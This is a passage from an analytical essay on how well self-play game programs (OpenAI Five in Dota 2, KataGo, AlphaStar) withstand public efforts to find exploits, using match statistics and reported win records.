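People needed 459 games to get their first win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. People had found simple tricks against the 2017 one-on-one bot in far fewer games, which supports his claim. This is probably the best evidence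 from human play that a program trained by self-play can withstand a deliberate public effort to exploit it.

The losses weren't evenly spread, however. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams that beat the program, so nearly all of them won only once. Engadget also mentions three other teams with three wins in a row, which doesn't quite fit these totals. If every team had the same 1% chance in each game it finished, a team that played 100 games would have less than one chance in ten million of winning ten. The ten-win team must have been far better than average at beating this program, either because it was very strong or because it had found a way to beat it.

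### How much searching the public did

A 99.4% win rate is an average over the teams that chose to play. The program would have the same win rate if every team had a 0.6% chance of beating it, or if it always lost to a few teams that together played 0.6% of the games and always beat the rest. In the second case, its exploitability would be 0.5, the maximum. The team that won ten games rules out the first case, but without knowing how many games that team lost, we can't say how close the program was to the second.

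Playing repeatedly against a program that doesn't change between games is a slow search for a best response, because the player can learn from each loss and anything they discover stays useful. The average Arena team played only 2.3 games, so most teams barely started this search. GamesBeat gives a 24% win rate for the teams that won at least once. If that figure pools all their games, those teams played about 175 games in total, or roughly six each. Persistence may have helped them find a way to win, or better teams may have enjoyed it more and kept playing.

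The event was also small compared with the program's training. At 45 minutes a game, its 7,257 games add up to about seven and a half months of play, and OpenAI Five's self-play produced that much in less than four minutes. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because people learn from far fewer games than programs do and, according to Brockman, Dota players worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses. Still, the cyclic adversary trained on about a million games against KataGo. For much of that time it won almost no games when KataGo searched deeply, and few people would have kept trying for that long.

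OpenAI Five also supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters and left out several items, so players could not use any exploit that depended on the excluded characters or items. The Arena results don't show how the program would do in the full game.

Irpan, writing before the event, expected somebody to find a simple trick, because the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. He also noted that professional teams had good reason to try, since a win would bring publicity and they could keep a loss private. If only successes become public, outsiders will overestimate how often attempts succeed. The Arena avoided this problem by recording every game automatically. Most games against KataGo take place on people's own computers, so nobody knows how many people tried to exploit it before 2022, or how hard they tried. Its clean record until then could mean that many attempts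 failed or that almost nobody tried.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

OpenAI notes that its program and DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, had both beaten good professionals in private before losing their live matches. AlphaStar lost its live match in January 2019 to Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who had played it in private but had not faced the version he beat. One game is too few to tell whether he found a repeatable weakness or just played well that day.

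Later that year, AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's public ladder and reached Grandmaster level, the highest league. Anonymity is sensible for measuring general strength, because opponents who know they are facing a program may change how they play. But it also prevents the kind of search that exposed the one-on-one Dota bot. Players couldn't prepare for AlphaStar without knowing which opponent it was, and because the ladder pairs players automatically, even someone who stumbled on a weakness would have had trouble getting a second game to test it.
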